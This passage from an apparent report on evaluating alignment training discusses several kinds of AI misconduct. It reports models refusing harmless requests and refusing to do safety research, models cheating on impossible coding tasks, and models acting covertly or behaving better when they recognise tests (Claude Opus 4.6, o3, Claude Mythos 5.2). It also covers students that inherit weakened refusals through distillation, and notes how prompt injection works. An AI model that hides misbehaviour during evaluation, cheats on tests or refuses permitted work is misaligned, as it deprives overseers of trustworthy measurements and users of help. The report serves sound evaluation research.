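The score fell in all ten comparisons, which also suggests a real loss. If the comparisons were independent and training were equally likely to raise or lower the score, this would happen about once in 1,000 times. The true probability is higher because the comparisons share the same 200 prompts and some share an untrained model, but chance is still a poor explanation.

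Even with the better significance test, failing to find a loss doesn't show that there was none. A developer who tests less carefully is also more likely to pass, because using fewer prompts makes a loss harder to find.

A non-inferiority test, common in drug trials, puts the burden of proof on the developer. The developer chooses in advance the largest loss that would be acceptable, called the margin, and may claim that ability is intact only if:

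lower end of the interval for (trained score − untrained score) > −margin

With a margin of 3 points, the example fails, since −19.3 is far below −3. With only 200 prompts, a model that had lost nothing would usually fail too, because the interval extends about 9 points either way. With a paired interval, which is narrower, a harmless method has an 80% chance of passing on about 870 prompts if training changes the verdict on 10% of them, half in each direction.

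The drop in instruction following also affects the safety result. Prompt injection works when a model obeys an instruction planted in the material it is reading. A model that has become worse at following any instruction will obey fewer planted ones, and its safety score will rise for that reason alone. To separate the two effects, a developer could put the same instruction in the user's request in one test and in a document in another. A real fix should reduce obedience only when the instruction is in the document.

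The same test works for claims about side effects on safety. A developer who says that a more honest student is no more likely than its teacher to help with cyberattacks should choose a margin for that claim too, rather than rely on the lack of a statistically significant difference.

### Claude Sonnet 5 trains Claude Opus 4.8

The ten main experiments used a strong model to improve much weaker ones. Chen and colleagues then used a weaker model to improve a stronger one, which is closer to the problem weak-to-strong research is meant to solve. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some alignment-related training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. The two models were close in ability, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 and the Opus version 158 on Epoch AI's general capability index.

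Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set contained about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets. Training on it closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit that covered ten failures together, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had all of its alignment training.

Neither the study nor Anthropic's summary reports Sonnet 5's own score on this audit. The student would be safer than its teacher by this measure if Sonnet 5 scored 60%, but not if it scored 75%. The trial therefore shows that a slightly weaker model can improve a stronger one's audit score, but not that the student surpassed its teacher. Running Sonnet 5 through the same audit would provide the missing score.

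The comparison with the released model is also less impressive than it looks. The audit was a fresh test in the main experiments, but here it guided the search, so the 65% is the best of more than 50 tries, and the report gives no result on a hidden test. Anthropic's full training also had to cover much more than these ten failures. Anthropic's estimate that the new data was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure therefore compares a narrow task with a much broader one.

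#### Limits on refusing and on noticing the test

The researchers rejected any version of Opus 4.8 that refused harmless requests more often or showed more awareness of being tested. They used the same limits in two week-long searches on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, where the effect is easier to see.

In the search on the smaller model, the top version scored 48.0 on a combined measure of the gap closed, but it refused too many harmless requests. The best version within the limits scored 21.6. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 exceeded the limit on refusing harmless requests. Without that limit, the reported safety gain would have more than doubled, but the model would have been less useful.

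The limit on over-refusal had the same weakness as the rule for ability, because a version failed only if its over-refusal was measurably above the limit. The winner's over-refusal rating was 1.047, with an interval that began exactly at the limit of 1.024. A search for the highest score tends to end at the edge of what the rules allow, so the winner probably refuses slightly more than the untrained model. A non-inferiority margin would have required evidence that the increase was small.

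### Students that recognise the test

A judge rated each conversation for awareness of testing, from 1 for no sign of awareness to 10 for a model that announced unprompted that someone was testing it. This rating covers only awareness that the model expresses. *Evaluation Awareness*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations less often (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often (11%).

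A model that gets better at recognising tests, without saying so, can show a large false gain in alignment. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it believes are tests and in 10% of all others. Before training, it recognises 20% of tests, so its measured rate of misbehaviour is 8.4%. If training raises recognition to 80% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 3.6%, even though the model still misbehaves 10% of the time in real use.

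In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the team also found that a model acted covertly less often when its reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it didn't, so they could not rule out that awareness of being tested had caused part of the improvement.

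In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise tests may appear harmless during evaluation and act differently once deployed.

Test awareness distorts a comparison of student and teacher most when one model has more of it than the other. A strong student of a weak teacher will probably recognise more tests, which gives it an unearned advantage in the comparison meant to show that weak-to-strong training worked. A developer should measure how often each model can identify a test when asked, as well as how often it mentions being tested unprompted. If the rates differ, the developer should make the tests more realistic until neither model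 can reliably tell them from real use, or at least compare the models on tests that neither recognises.

A test may also find no misbehavior because the model refused the task. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no cases. But two of the models frequently refused to do the research, which left fewer cases in which sabotage could have appeared.

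### From test questions to realistic tasks

Two OpenAI studies from 2026 show how differently alignment training can transfer. The first, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, tested a proposal to teach models good conduct through example documents. It compared three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 invented documents in which AI systems choose good actions, another on the same number in which they choose bad ones, and the third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training, without any safety training.

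| Type of test | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions close to the documents | good documents best, then no documents, then bad documents |
| Chat | good and bad documents mostly level; both equal to or above no documents |
| Tasks in which the model acts as an agent | no significant difference on average |

A developer who had used only the multiple-choice questions would have reported a success. The chat results are more informative because they include the version trained on bad documents, which did better than the version trained on good ones on a test of concern for human well-being. Training on any documents about AI alignment may therefore have helped in chat, with little benefit from the good examples. OpenAI adds that such training might make models more aware of tests, which the experiment did not check.

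Jagadeesh and colleagues got much broader transfer by rewarding good conduct directly. They wrote realistic conversations designed to test traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. These made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data, while a comparison model received the same amount of training without them. The first model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

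A model that practised good conduct only in health conversations improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On impossible programming tasks, where a model can pass the tests only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. It gained 3.7 points on a general test of misalignment, but that gain could be due to chance.

#### Testing the rival explanations

The team ran several of the controls that an alignment claim needs. To test whether the conversations alone had helped, they trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. The reward must have mattered, because this model did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, while the model rewarded for good traits improved on seven.

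More frequent refusals explain only part of the gain. On the questions that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

Sixteen of the evaluations were built from real user data, which should reduce the influence of test recognition. The trained model was better on 14 of them, but by only 3.6 points on average. The published averages imply a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37, roughly three times as much. The model may behave better when a situation looks artificial, or the real conversations may have covered other behaviours or left less room for improvement. Testing the same behaviours with both real and invented prompts would help separate these explanations.

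Greater ability is harder to rule out as an explanation for the better alignment scores. The trained model also gained 4.7 points on GPQA and 7.1 on a difficult programming benchmark. Jagadeesh and colleagues present these gains as evidence that alignment training did no damage. But a more capable model may also make fewer factual and medical errors, which would raise several of the alignment scores. Greater ability is less likely to explain the drop in cheating on impossible tasks, because more skill doesn't make an honest solution possible.

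The team also tested whether the improvement would persist under a harmful prompt and after harmful training. On five health evaluations, a prompt telling the model to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the comparison model's average score from 0.395 to 0.144. The trained model's score fell from 0.455 to about 0.336, less than half as far. The trained model also resisted later training on bad medical advice, but the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so any long course of reinforcement learning might have had a similar effect.

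The two studies differ in too many ways to show why only one method transferred. One trained the model on stories early in training, and the other rewarded the model's own behaviour late in training. Both show how to test whether alignment improved, but neither compares a student with its teacher, so they don't show that a student became better aligned than the model or people that supervised it.

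### Traits that the training data does not show

A student can also pick up a teacher's faults from examples that look harmless. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, made two teachers less likely to refuse requests by altering their internal activity. Students then trained on the altered teachers' answers to exclusively harmless questions, while control students trained on the unaltered teachers' answers to the same questions. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model complied with when the alteration was strongest.

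| Model family | Altered teacher | Its student | Control student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 60 | 6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 97 | 33 | 2 |

A developer could truthfully report that both students are safer than their teachers, even though the Qwen student complied with ten times as many harmful requests as the control student.

Konig and colleagues measured how much of the damage passed to the student by dividing the increase in the student's harmful replies by the increase in the teacher's. This ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61 for Qwen, where 4 is the unaltered teacher's count, and 0.32 for Llama. The student's harmful replies did not always rise gradually with the teacher's. When a milder alteration made the Llama teacher comply with 45 requests, its student complied with only 5.

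The experiment had no control in which the teacher was altered randomly by the same amount, so some of the damage may come from altering the teacher at all rather than from weakening its refusals. The effect also seems to depend on the teacher and student sharing a base model. But distillation within one model family is common, and reading the training examples would not have revealed the problem. A developer should therefore test the student on harms that don't appear in its training data.
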